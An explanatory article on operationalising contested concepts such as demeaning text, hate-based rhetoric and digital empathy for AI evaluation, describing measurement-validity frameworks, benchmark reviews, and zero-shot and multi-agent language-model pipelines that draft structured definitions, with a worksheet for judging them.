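# Using language models to define and specify contested concepts for AI evaluation

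## What does it mean to operationalise a contested concept, and why do AI evaluations often skip the definition?

A contested concept, such as "harm" or "fairness", is one that informed people define differently for defensible reasons. To operationalise it is to turn it into a procedure that produces labels or scores. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this whenever they test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, for bias, deception or reasoning. They usually use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's answers. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, benchmark scores influence testing before release, procurement guidelines and the documentation that developers publish with their models. Yet many benchmarks are named after a broad concept but don't clearly define it. In 2026 researchers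 began to test whether language models could write the missing definitions.

### One word, two scores

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. In 2021, the language researcher Su Lin Blodgett proposed a definition of demeaning that covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and anything else that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) thought this was not specific enough about how demeaning appears in language. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, their paper, gives a narrower definition based on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that studies what people do by saying things. Under this definition, a text is demeaning if it disempowers a group by setting it apart from other groups. If the text also presents some trait as a mark of genuine membership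 in the group, it counts as stereotyping instead. If it makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, for instance by denying that a group within it exists, it counts as erasure.

Corvi and colleagues illustrate the three categories with sentences from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for training toxicity classifiers. They class "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" as demeaning, "Gay men are not very masculine" as stereotyping, and "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" as erasure. An annotator using Blodgett's wording could reasonably mark all three as demeaning, since each attaches something offensive to a group or threatens its members' dignity. If a chatbot produced these sentences, annotators could correctly count three as demeaning under Blodgett's definition but only one under Corvi and colleagues' definition.

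Hate speech raises the same difficulty. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, contrast a practical reading, speech that promotes violence, with a normative one, speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much the choice of definition affects a language model's labelling. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack or a mention of coded language. They recombined most of the elements into new definitions with uniform wording. Three small open models then classified texts from three datasets, with a different definition in the prompt each time.

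The effect was sizeable and uneven. On one dataset, Mistral's score for agreement with the dataset's own labels ranged from 53.0 to 62.2 out of 100, depending on the definition. On another, Llama-3 scored 84.8 with no definition and 76.7 with the one the dataset's creators had used, while Flan-T5 improved with every definition it received. Because the reference labels stayed fixed, these figures do not show how much a change of definition would alter an estimate of the amount of hate speech. Some of the variation also comes from phrasing, since on one dataset two definitions with the same elements but different wording gave different results. The models are also several generations old. Even so, Melis and colleagues found that individual clauses had specific effects. When they told Mistral that some offensive statements are not hateful, its error rate on harmless text that resembles hate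 speech fell from 34.8% to 23.3%.

### Four levels between a word and a number

Political scientists met this problem well before AI developers did. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), which is mainly about democracy, contrasts concepts such as "triangle", which people routinely understand in a single way, with contested concepts, where a researcher has to choose among several plausible meanings. It sets out a framework with four levels, which *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted to generative AI. The top level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. The third consists of measurement instruments, such as classifiers, annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

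Systematisation leads from the first level to the second, and it happens before anyone labels any text. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues begin by choosing which groups to consider (in their example, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a working definition such as Blodgett's. Because that definition can still be read in many ways, they then draw on social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern gets an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. Adding up the counts gives the extent of demeaning text in that output.

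In operationalisation, the team turns the definition into instruments. It decides who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The team also writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilot studies to find ambiguities. In the next process, application, the team uses the finished instruments on a sample of outputs to produce the measurements. Finally, in what Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, the team examines whether the instruments and measurements are valid and revises whatever failed. Adcock and Collier called the first process "conceptualization" and the third "scoring cases".

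The word "operationalise" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it broadly, for the whole path from an abstract phenomenon to concrete tasks and metrics. Wallach and colleagues use it only for the step from a systematised concept to instruments. The narrow sense is useful because it treats defining the concept as a separate task, which people can do well, do badly or skip.

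Keeping the two steps apart also helps people see what they disagree about. Adcock and Collier give the example of Mexico before its long-dominant party lost the presidency in 2000. Suppose a study gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy. One critic may object that the indicator does not capture democracy as the study defines it, which is a dispute about measurement. Another may reject the definition itself, perhaps because it ignores social and economic outcomes, and better scoring will not resolve that dispute about the concept.

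The same two kinds of objection arise with demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues imagine readers objecting that the list of patterns omits praise that calls people with disabilities "inspirational". Corvi and colleagues would place such praise under stereotyping, which in their view can glorify a group as well as stigmatise it. Annotators cannot settle where it belongs, but a written list of patterns lets people who have never built a classifier join the argument. If the choice were made only in a model's training labels, they would struggle even to find it.

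### What validity requires

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a tendency to demean. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues describe it as how far a benchmark score supports claims about the target phenomenon. Adcock and Collier insist that researchers check validity against the systematised concept. If they check against a background concept with several competing meanings, they may reach a different verdict for each meaning. So the validity of a benchmark for "safety" or "reasoning" can't be settled without a written definition.

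HELM Safety, a widely known suite of tests, combines five benchmarks into one average. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* notes that readers commonly take this average as a measurement of model safety. The audit instead examines the validity of a single dataset as a measure of a narrower construct, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, because validity is practical to assess only at that level.

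An evaluation needs more than a definition of the concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes stating any measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". A team might measure the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in a search chatbot's outputs (instances) under current use in the United States (population). Or it might measure a tutoring system's average (amount) performance (concept) on test questions (instances) from a Korean university entrance exam (population).

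Each of the four slots needs its own explicit definition, and a poor definition of any one can spoil the result. A team that wants to know how common stereotyping is in ordinary use will probably overestimate it by a wide margin if it samples from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. The choice of instance also matters, because an output may look like stereotyping on its own but harmless next to the question that prompted it, or the reverse. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the template lists what a team must specify but gives no guidance on how to do it. It also doesn't help a team decide which concept is worth measuring.

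### How often the definition is missing

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only at a high level. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to fill the gaps with their own understanding, so one worker might count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another might not. Tests for regurgitation, the tendency of a model to repeat its training data word for word, also require seemingly technical choices, such as whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts as a near-verbatim copy. Courts and regulators care about these choices because regurgitation is central to disputes over privacy and copyright.

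The review by Bean and colleagues provides the best evidence on how common the problem is. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer recorded how it defined the phenomenon being tested, which tasks and metrics it used, and what it claimed.

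The reviewers found a definition in 78.2% of the articles. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for a phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", that has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition, and a further 37% had a disputed one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of power and injustice in AI evaluation, reports the same result as "more than half". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

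A benchmark for a contested concept has to pick one meaning and state it, so a disputed definition is not a fault in itself. The 47.8% therefore reflects how contested the field's targets are more than how badly researchers define them. The 78.2% probably overstates how often articles define their phenomena adequately. An article could count as having defined its phenomenon with a single sentence like StereoSet's, although Wallach and colleagues would say that such a definition barely begins the work of systematisation.

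The coding was also imperfect. On 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests that developers run on their own models.

### Why researchers skip the step

The most obvious reason evaluations skip the definition is that writing one takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team must put into words something it may grasp only by intuition, list the many forms the concept can take, and find criteria that separate real cases from near misses. The definition must be tight enough to settle the scope, but too much detail can make it exclude cases that belong and include cases that do not. Good practice in the social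 sciences is to draw on the academic literature, domain experts and the people the concept affects, all of which takes time. Corvi and eleven colleagues, for example, drew on speech act theory, linguistic anthropology and sociolinguistics to define three words.

Agarwal and colleagues name two easier alternatives to writing a careful definition. One is to define the concept by whatever is easy to measure. The other is to ask crowdworkers to label examples as they see fit, then use a classifier trained on those labels in place of a definition. The first is common in safety testing. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs falling into one of two classes, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those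 gave a principled justification for the distinction. Many benchmarks count refusals or matching keywords, which are easy to record but are not the same as harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Published benchmarks don't readily show how people arrive at such substitutes. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from late 2023 with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. They had built models to predict things like a patient's "healthcare need", and each project required a target variable, a recorded quantity that stands in for the concept. They tended to start from the data they already had and adjust the target until it worked. One participant wanted to predict health complications of diabetes and first chose a cardiovascular outcome. That proved hard to predict, so the participant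 kept the goal of predicting "health complications" but switched the target to kidney function, which was closely related to the model's input data.

Participants were flexible about validity and much stricter about predictive accuracy. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is likely because accuracy can be reduced to a single number, while judging validity requires combining several kinds of evidence. A team under pressure can see at once that it has missed an accuracy target, but it has no equally clear sign that its definition is weak.

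This evidence is indirect because the participants built predictive models rather than tests of generative AI. The researchers also recruited them through their own professional networks. The participants were not careless, however. One abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease after realising that the patients in the training data had already looked ill to their doctors, unlike most of the people the model would screen. Guerdan and colleagues also argue against simply following the textbook order of definition first and data second. They argue that improvisation sometimes produces good solutions that nobody would have planned, and that tools should support it.

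Wallach and colleagues would accept part of this. They expect teams to revise their definitions in response to cost and feasibility, and Adcock and Collier included such revision in the original framework. Wallach and colleagues tell practitioners who say they have no time or budget for social scientists that the framework does not require them, though consulting them is wise when the stakes are high. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the definition a team should write before its data and deadlines start to influence it.

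Agarwal and colleagues propose to make that early work easier by having language models draft the definitions. One version used a single prompt, and another used several model agents with separate roles. They present the drafts as starting points for people to inspect and refine, and do not argue for full automation. Their case is much stronger when the drafts are compared with having no explicit definition, which they say is often the alternative in practice, than when they are compared with a careful definition by experts. They did not study whether practitioners would find the work easier with such help, so that benefit is still a conjecture.

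## How do zero-shot and multi-agent pipelines write a definition?

Agarwal and colleagues tried their two pipelines on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, which is roughly how well a chatbot recognises a user's feelings and responds to them. Both pipelines ran on o3, a 2025 reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Each starts from a short description of the concept and ends with a definition in a fixed format, but they differ in how much of the work in between the researchers spelled out for the model.

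### The format of the definition

Agarwal and colleagues call the format a concept spec. It is a set of patterns, each describing one way in which the concept can appear in an AI system's output. If C is the background concept, the spec is a set {P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ} that should cover, between its members, all the ways C can appear. Each pattern has four parts:

Pᵢ = ⟨T, K, Z, Θ⟩

T is the template, a sentence with blanks in it. K is a list of key terms and their definitions. Z is the set of slots, the blanks in the template. Each slot has a list of possible values, each defined. Θ (theta) is the list of theories that justify the pattern, such as a legal standard or a finding from social psychology.

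A slot can also hold other slots instead of values. Agarwal and colleagues nested slots this way when they converted a published account of digital empathy into the format by hand, dividing empathy into affective, cognitive and motivational dimensions with finer components below them. Neither pipeline produced specs with nested slots.

Agarwal and colleagues use such a rigid format because they want a definition to have clear components, connect the concept to things people can observe, and draw distinctions fine enough for a measurement instrument to use. They claim that prose alone cannot do all this, but they do not test the claim.

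One example is an older definition of hate-based rhetoric, from researchers who labelled posts on the social network Gab. One of its main categories, "assault on human dignity", covers claims that a group is inferior, comparisons with subhuman creatures, slurs meant to cause harm, hateful stereotypes and support for white supremacy. A team that labels a chatbot's outputs this way learns how many assault human dignity, but not how many contain slurs or how many contain stereotypes, and these problems may need different fixes.

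A careful author can define terms, point to observable features and draw fine distinctions in ordinary paragraphs. A more modest argument for the format is that it makes omissions easy to see. When Agarwal and colleagues converted the Gab definition by hand, the entry for sexual orientation had a name but an empty definition. A reader could easily miss the same gap in a page of prose.

Agarwal and colleagues say that other structures may be better than this format for concepts with several levels of sub-concepts, or for concepts that depend on what the user and the system do together. The format also has no place for a rule that combines separate indicators into a measurement, which Wallach and colleagues require. An annotator can use a spec for hate-based rhetoric to identify a slur and a call for deportation in a text, but the spec has no rule for deciding whether that text is more hateful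 than one containing two slurs, so the team using it has to add one.

### Describing what a text does

The idea of a pattern comes from Corvi and colleagues, who took it from speech act theory. The theory separates three aspects of an utterance. For "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words and their order. The illocution is the purpose, here a request. The perlocution is any resulting effect, intended or not, such as someone passing the salt.

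"This food needs salt!" and "May I have the salt, please?" can both be requests for salt. A list of phrases would miss most such requests, whereas a description of the act covers phrasings nobody has thought of yet. Corvi and colleagues therefore wrote their taxonomy of harmful text at the level of illocution, the act a speaker performs by saying something. One of their patterns is equating a group with a child, an animal, a disease or an object, as in "[Social group] are such babies". A related pattern is noting childlike characteristics, as in "Why are [social group] always whining?" The two sentences share almost no words, but both present the group as less than fully adult. Agarwal and colleagues kept this approach and turned placeholders such as "[social group]" into slots with listed values.

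These patterns describe a system's behaviour but not its consequences. Corvi and colleagues classify harm as perlocutionary because it consists of effects, such as the strengthening of an unjust social hierarchy. An earlier taxonomy listed "lack of public participation" as a harm, but they argue that researchers can't measure this by reading a chatbot's outputs and would do better to study people's behaviour over time. Similarly, a concept spec can help a team find dehumanising text, but learning how that text affects its readers takes a different kind of study.

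Intention is a harder problem because many versions of speech act theory define an act by what the speaker means to accomplish, and Corvi and colleagues reject the idea that a language model intends anything. They instead define the act by what a human reader would take the text to be doing, given the usual conventions of language. The Gab definition could ask whether someone used a slur "in a manner intended to wound" because a person had written each post, but that test makes little sense for a chatbot.

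Both pipelines were instructed to define hate-based rhetoric in AI-generated text, yet both wrote some criteria that fit human speakers better. The zero-shot spec has a value for cases where the author promises to commit the violence personally, and the multi-agent spec defines a threat as a statement of the speaker's "intent to harm". Annotators can still apply these definitions to AI-generated text by asking how a reader would interpret it, as Corvi and colleagues recommend, but neither spec includes this instruction.

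### One pattern applied to one sentence

The first pattern in the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric has this template: "The text references [TARGET_GROUP] and conveys [HATE_EXPRESSION] toward that group." Its key terms define a target group as people who share at least one protected characteristic, and a hate expression as language that is derogatory, dehumanising, threatening or inciting. Its theories include the United Nations' 2019 strategy on hate speech. Agarwal and colleagues also give a shortened version of the pattern with fewer slot values.

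For the sentence "Followers of [religion] never pay their debts", where [religion] stands for any faith, an annotator marks each value 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not.

| Slot | Value | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | Race or ethnicity | 0 | The sentence mentions neither |
| Target group | Religion | 1 | It names a faith community |
| Target group | Gender, sexual orientation or gender identity | 0 | It mentions none of these |
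| Target group | Disability, age, caste or class | 0 | It mentions none of these |
| Hate expression | Slur | 0 | It contains no derogatory epithet |
| Hate expression | Negative stereotype | 1 | It claims that the whole group shares a bad trait |
| Hate expression | Dehumanisation or demonisation | 0 | It makes no comparison with animals, disease or an existential threat |

The sentence fits the pattern because both slots have a value marked. The two positive labels also record the type of hateful text and its target, so a team could later count stereotypes about religious groups separately from slurs about ethnic ones.

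Changing the sentence to "Some followers of [religion] are in debt" removes the claim about the whole group, so every hate expression gets a 0 and the pattern no longer fits. Whether the religion label applies is less certain. The full spec defines the value as references to faith communities, and the new sentence clearly contains one. But the entry also gives a harmless sentence about Muslims fasting during Ramadan as a "non-hate example", so the definition supports two readings. One annotator might apply the value only in hateful text, while another might mark the religion and use the hate expressions to decide whether the text is hateful.

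Applying the whole spec takes longer. Its seven patterns contain 116 slot values, although 63 of those are the same nine target groups repeated in each pattern. The original sentence about debts could also earn labels under a pattern about pseudo-scientific and legal justifications for discrimination. That pattern has a slot for supposedly inferior traits, which includes moral corruption, and a habit of not paying debts arguably counts. The religion label would apply again too. But the sentence offers no such justification and calls for no discriminatory consequence, so an annotator has to decide whether individual values can apply when the whole pattern does not.

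### The zero-shot systematiser

A zero-shot prompt asks a model to do a task without showing it any worked examples. The prompt for the zero-shot systematiser, which Agarwal and colleagues also call the direct systematiser, names the concept, briefly describes what systematisation involves, and gives the criteria for a good result and the concept spec format. The criteria come from the same validation worksheet that human experts later used to score the specs.

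The model does everything else without guidance. It chooses which theories to rely on, how many patterns to write, where the concept ends and which groups to list. The procedure has no separate literature search, so the references presumably come from what o3 learned in training. No second agent examines the draft.

For hate-based rhetoric, o3 wrote three patterns with 34 slot values. The first covers text that demeans a protected class through slurs, negative stereotypes, profane insults or mockery. The second covers text that encourages or praises harm against a protected class, with a slot for whether the speaker, the audience or a third party would carry out the harm. The third covers text that portrays people as animals, vermin, diseases, objects or monsters. Each pattern cites a recognisable body of work, such as Susan Benesch's research on dangerous speech for the second. Benesch uses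 the term for speech that makes an audience more likely to condone or join in violence against a group. Most slot values come with an example and a counterexample, which help annotators more than a bare definition would.

The spec also lists protected classes inconsistently, which a second look should have caught. The first pattern lists eight kinds, the second six and the third only four. The third omits sexual orientation, disability, age and caste, although the spec's own definition of a protected class mentions the first three. A text that compared disabled people to vermin would match the third pattern's description, but none of the pattern's listed values would fit its target. One of the pattern's own examples, which likens gay people to a disease, has the same problem.

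The zero-shot spec for digital empathy is tidier, with three patterns that follow a common division in psychology. In the first, the system names the user's emotion and its cause. In the second, it expresses support, for instance through sympathy or congratulation. In the third, it offers practical help suited to the user's needs. Every slot in all three patterns ends with the value "other", so no case can fall outside the lists, but the annotator has to decide the hard cases. If a chatbot responds to grief with a joke, the joke falls under "other" supportive affect, and the spec gives no criteria for deciding whether it was supportive at all.

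### The multi-agent systematiser

The multi-agent systematiser divides the task into reviewing literature, consulting people and revising drafts, which are the jobs that social scientists do by hand. It assigns each job to one or more agents, which are instances of a language model with separate instructions and roles.

The first stage is a literature review. A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps and writes a detailed report on the concept. All later agents work with this report or material derived from it.

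The second stage simulates a discussion among experts, using a version of the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s as an alternative to face-to-face debate. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The organisers send the experts a series of questionnaires and tell them between rounds what the group has said so far. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, adds that the organisers keep the answers anonymous and express the group's opinion as a statistic. In most of the exercises he describes, opinions converged, mainly between the first round and the second. Where researchers could check the answers, accuracy also improved from round to round.

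Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study with human experts takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They built a version in which language models play the experts and estimate quantities, such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds. A mediator model summarises the estimates and the reasons for them, the panel revises, and the researchers average the final estimates. When panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, their estimates correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. That test used a single round, so it is better evidence for the accuracy of the models' estimates than for the value of the discussion.

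A panel that defines a concept produces a list of phenomena, which can't be averaged, and there is no true list of the forms of hate to compare it with. Agarwal and colleagues therefore replace Delphi's statistical summary with the judgement of a moderator agent, which decides which proposals to merge and which to keep apart. Dalkey and Helmer wanted a reliable consensus, but Agarwal and colleagues use the discussion to bring up a broad range of observable phenomena that might be relevant. They do not present the discussion as a reproduction of any real group's views.

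The discussion begins with a panel selector, an agent that uses the research report to choose a varied set of personas. For hate-based rhetoric it chose eleven:

- an international human-rights lawyer and a scholar of the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States
- a computational linguist and a sociolinguist
- an extremism analyst, a content moderator and a community advocate
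- a trauma psychologist and an AI ethicist
- a data annotation specialist and a policy regulator

Each persona has a description of its expertise. The sociolinguist's, for example, covers slurs, multilingual usage and dog whistles, which are phrases with a hateful meaning that only some listeners recognise. The expert agents independently propose phenomena, the theories behind them and examples. The moderator combines the proposals into one list and sends it back for another round.

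Agarwal and colleagues published a shortened log of the three rounds. In the first, the lawyer proposed "legalistic disenfranchisement", in which hostility is expressed as constitutional or security policy without open insult. It tied this to the doctrine of abuse of rights in international law. The computational linguist proposed disguised signals, such as coded slogans, numbers that stand for words, and spellings that get past automatic filters. The community advocate proposed identity erasure, such as systematic misgendering. The moderator sorted the first round's proposals into five families: explicit incitement, coded hate, denial of identity, advocacy of discriminatory policies, and pseudo-scientific justification.

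In the second round, the extremism analyst added conspiracy theories and stories about one population "replacing" another, citing Gordon Allport's 1954 book on prejudice. The content moderator, a persona separate from the agent running the discussion, added claims that a group endangers children or public safety, drawing on Stanley Cohen's 1972 study of moral panics. The agent running the discussion then separated portrayals of a group as a threat from proposals to exclude it, and separated coded language from conspiracy stories.

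By the third round, the experts had come to agree that hate-based rhetoric goes beyond slurs and calls for violence. The moderator kept five further kinds of rhetoric as the core of the concept: legalistic exclusion, pseudo-scientific claims of inferiority, coded signals, identity erasure, and appeals to fear about population change or child safety.

The discussion clearly widened the concept, since the zero-shot spec has no separate place for most of these families. The final agreement is weaker evidence that the list is right, because all eleven personas ran on the same model, and model groups may agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's pre-discussion answer. In the two closest comparisons, the agent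 groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups by 34 to 44 percentage points, and their consensus did not track accuracy. Defining hate is a very different task, so the size of that gap may not carry over. But a team should give agreement among the personas less weight than agreement among eleven people with separate careers.

The third stage turns the discussion into a spec. A synthesiser agent writes a draft from the research report and the moderator's final list. A validator agent scores the draft on the worksheet, along with the report and the list, and the synthesiser uses its comments to write the next version. The zero-shot prompt contains the same criteria, but o3 has to apply them while it writes. The validator applies them to a finished draft, so it can more easily spot contradictions between distant parts.

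The validator mainly checks general criteria, such as whether each component is unambiguous. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) uses more demanding criticism. In one step, a model must invent a realistic scenario that the current definition would misclassify. In the next, a model must repair the definition without changing the subject, making the definition trivial or simply listing exceptions. A validator with those instructions would have to test a definition against particular cases and could not approve it just because it looked complete.

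### What the extra stages changed

The finished multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric has seven patterns: direct hate expression, calls for harmful action, pseudo-scientific or legal justifications, claims that a majority is the victim of a minority, disguised insults, support for hateful ideologies, and stereotypes that a model introduces unprompted. The spec defines its nine target groups once and refers back to them in later patterns, so the list doesn't shrink as it does in the zero-shot version.

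The additional patterns matter for sentences such as "[Group] are pushing us out of our own towns, so we need tougher laws to protect ourselves." The multi-agent spec has a pattern for this, in which the majority is the supposed victim, the group is the target, and a restrictive law is the proposed defence. The closest pattern in the zero-shot spec is encouraging harm, which lists violence, exclusion or deportation, loss of civil rights, and economic harm. A law with no stated content fits none of these cleanly, so an annotator might well mark the sentence as harmless.

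Adding patterns can also add difficulties. The seventh pattern covers stereotypes that the user didn't request, as when someone asks about cooking and receives a remark about a religious group. An annotator can't apply it from the output alone, because the user's message determines whether the remark was unprompted. Agarwal and colleagues say their format may poorly handle concepts that depend on what both the user and the system do, and this pattern is close to that kind of concept.

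For digital empathy, the extra stages changed both the number and style of the definitions. The multi-agent spec again has seven patterns, including some that the zero-shot version lacks, such as matching the user's tone, admitting to being an AI, and correcting a misunderstanding. Many of its values are almost mechanical. It uses a short list of words to identify sadness and explicitly excludes "you're feeling bad" as ambiguous. It measures tone matching partly by counting emojis and exclamation marks. Rules like these are easy to apply consistently, but a chatbot could satisfy many of them without showing much understanding of the user.

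Both pipelines used o3, so a stronger model cannot explain these differences. But the multi-agent systematiser adds a literature search, a panel, repeated criticism and much more computation all at once, so the comparison cannot show which addition produced the broader coverage. A single prompt with the research report attached might have achieved much of that coverage. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which components are necessary.

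### What people can inspect afterwards

The zero-shot systematiser produces only the finished spec. A reader can look up the works it cites, but has no record of what else the model considered or why it stopped at three patterns. The multi-agent systematiser also provides the research report and the discussion log, including the moderator's summaries. Agarwal and colleagues intend the theories listed in each pattern to help readers find the reasons for including that pattern in this material.

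Readers can do some of this tracing even with the shortened log. The lawyer's proposal about legal language appears in the spec as a "legalistic bureaucratic" way of justifying discrimination. The coded slogans the computational linguist raised appear as a method of disguising hate, and the moral panics the content moderator raised appear as another form of justification.

The moderator kept identity erasure as one of the core families at the end of the third round, but the finished spec has no pattern or slot value for it. The nearest thing is an example under gender identity in which trans women are called men. An annotator could mark the target of that sentence but would struggle to mark a hate expression, since it contains no slur and doesn't obviously stereotype, dehumanise or demonise. Corvi and colleagues do have a pattern for such sentences, which covers denying that a subgroup really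 belongs to the larger group. If the published log and spec come from the same run, the category disappeared while the synthesiser and validator were working on the drafts. Someone with only the spec could not have told whether it had ever come up.

Few people will check this closely, because each full log is more than a hundred pages long. The two experts who reviewed the material said that rigorously examining a whole log was infeasible.

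Some claims in the specs need checking. For example, the multi-agent spec for digital empathy tests whether a chatbot has paraphrased the user by limiting how many words its reply may share with the user's message. The spec bases this limit on a "small pilot" in which annotators reached an agreement of at least 0.75, but it cites no source for the pilot, and none of the pipeline's stages involves annotators. The pilot may come from a study that the research agent found, or o3 may have invented it. Until someone finds the source, a team should treat the limit as arbitrary.

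Agarwal and colleagues offer the specs as drafts for people to refine, and the format makes some revisions easy. To restore identity erasure, an editor could add one value to the first pattern's list of hate expressions, with a definition, an example and a counterexample, without changing the rest of the spec. This might take a few minutes, but the editor would first have to notice that identity erasure was missing.

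## By what criteria can a machine-written definition be judged?

Gaps such as the omission of identity erasure are easy to overlook in a long spec that looks finished. Agarwal and colleagues built two tools for examining specs. The first is a validation worksheet, which helps people find faults in a definition by having them answer set questions and give scores. The second is a calculation called information recoverability, which compares two definitions that divide the same concept into different categories by measuring how well the labels from one spec predict the labels from the other.

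### The worksheet's six attributes

Evaluators score six attributes of a definition from 1 to 5. They judge clarity, operationalisability and granularity from the spec itself, and provenance, completeness and salience from the record of how it was developed. That record may be a research report and discussion log or, for a human-written definition, the original paper and its coding manual.

| Attribute | Judged from | Main question | Score of 5 | Score of 1 |
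|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Spec | Does each component have an unambiguous definition, used consistently? | Every component does, and non-experts can easily follow the definitions | Multiple unresolved gaps, ambiguities or inconsistencies, or definitions that non-experts struggle to follow |
| Operationalisability | Spec | Do the components correspond to things people can observe? | A team could readily turn them into datasets, annotation tools or metrics | It is unclear how anyone would measure the concept |
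| Granularity | Spec | Can a team separate the cases it needs to tell apart? | The spec states what the concept includes and excludes | The spec is too broad and its definitions lack precision |
| Provenance | Record | Why is each component included, and are the cited sources real and relevant? | Strong grounding in theory, traceable sources and a rigorously described literature review | No grounding in theory |
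| Completeness | Record | What does this definition cover that its rivals miss, and the reverse? | The authors compared several alternatives and fully understood the differences | The authors considered no other perspectives or gaps |
| Salience | Record | Does the definition suit its context and the people it concerns? | It fits both closely | It is irrelevant to them |

Between the extremes, a score can depend on whether a spec's writers acknowledge its flaws. A spec with some unclear definitions earns 4 for clarity if its writers recommend revisions and 3 if they justify the flaws. Without such comments, minor flaws lower the score to 2 and multiple flaws lower it to 1. This scale suits research papers, which can include a section on limitations. A model that returns only a spec has nowhere to discuss flaws, so if the scale is read literally, one minor flaw lowers its score from 5 to 2.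 The clarity scale also doesn't adjust for length. A spec with 116 slot values is much more likely to contain multiple flaws than one with 34, even if each value is written with equal care.

Some of the criteria's names are slightly misleading. The completeness score depends on how thoroughly someone compared the definition with its alternatives, so a definition with a known, well-documented gap could still earn a 5. The top score for granularity requires explicit boundaries, not especially fine divisions. For salience, the worksheet lists a demonstration of stakeholder involvement as supporting evidence, but the scale measures only relevance and fit, so an evaluator could give a 5 to a definition that none of the people it affects had seen.

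Agarwal and colleagues leave the last three attributes blank for the zero-shot systematiser, which keeps no record of its process. They could still have scored part of provenance by checking whether the works the spec cites exist and support its patterns.

Both pipelines included these criteria in their instructions, so a high score partly shows that the model followed instructions. The researchers who defined hate-based rhetoric for Gab posts were not given these criteria, which puts their definition at a disadvantage in any comparison on the worksheet.

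### Where the criteria come from

The worksheet combines advice from five works in political science, psycholinguistics, philosophy and environmental policy. The broadest set of criteria comes from Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, which lists eight:

- familiarity, or fit with established usage
- resonance, or how well the term sticks in the mind
- parsimony, or brevity in both the term and its definition
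- coherence, or how well the defining attributes belong together
- differentiation, or how clearly the concept stands apart from its neighbours
- depth, or how much else the things it covers have in common
- theoretical utility, or its usefulness in building theories
- field utility, or its effect on neighbouring concepts

Gerring illustrates these criteria with "ideology", for which he counts at least 35 possible attributes in the literature. Some scholars define it as ideas that promote social change and others as ideas that prevent it. A coherent definition has to choose between the two or find a single principle behind both. A well-differentiated definition has to separate ideology from "worldview", "political culture" and several other near-synonyms.

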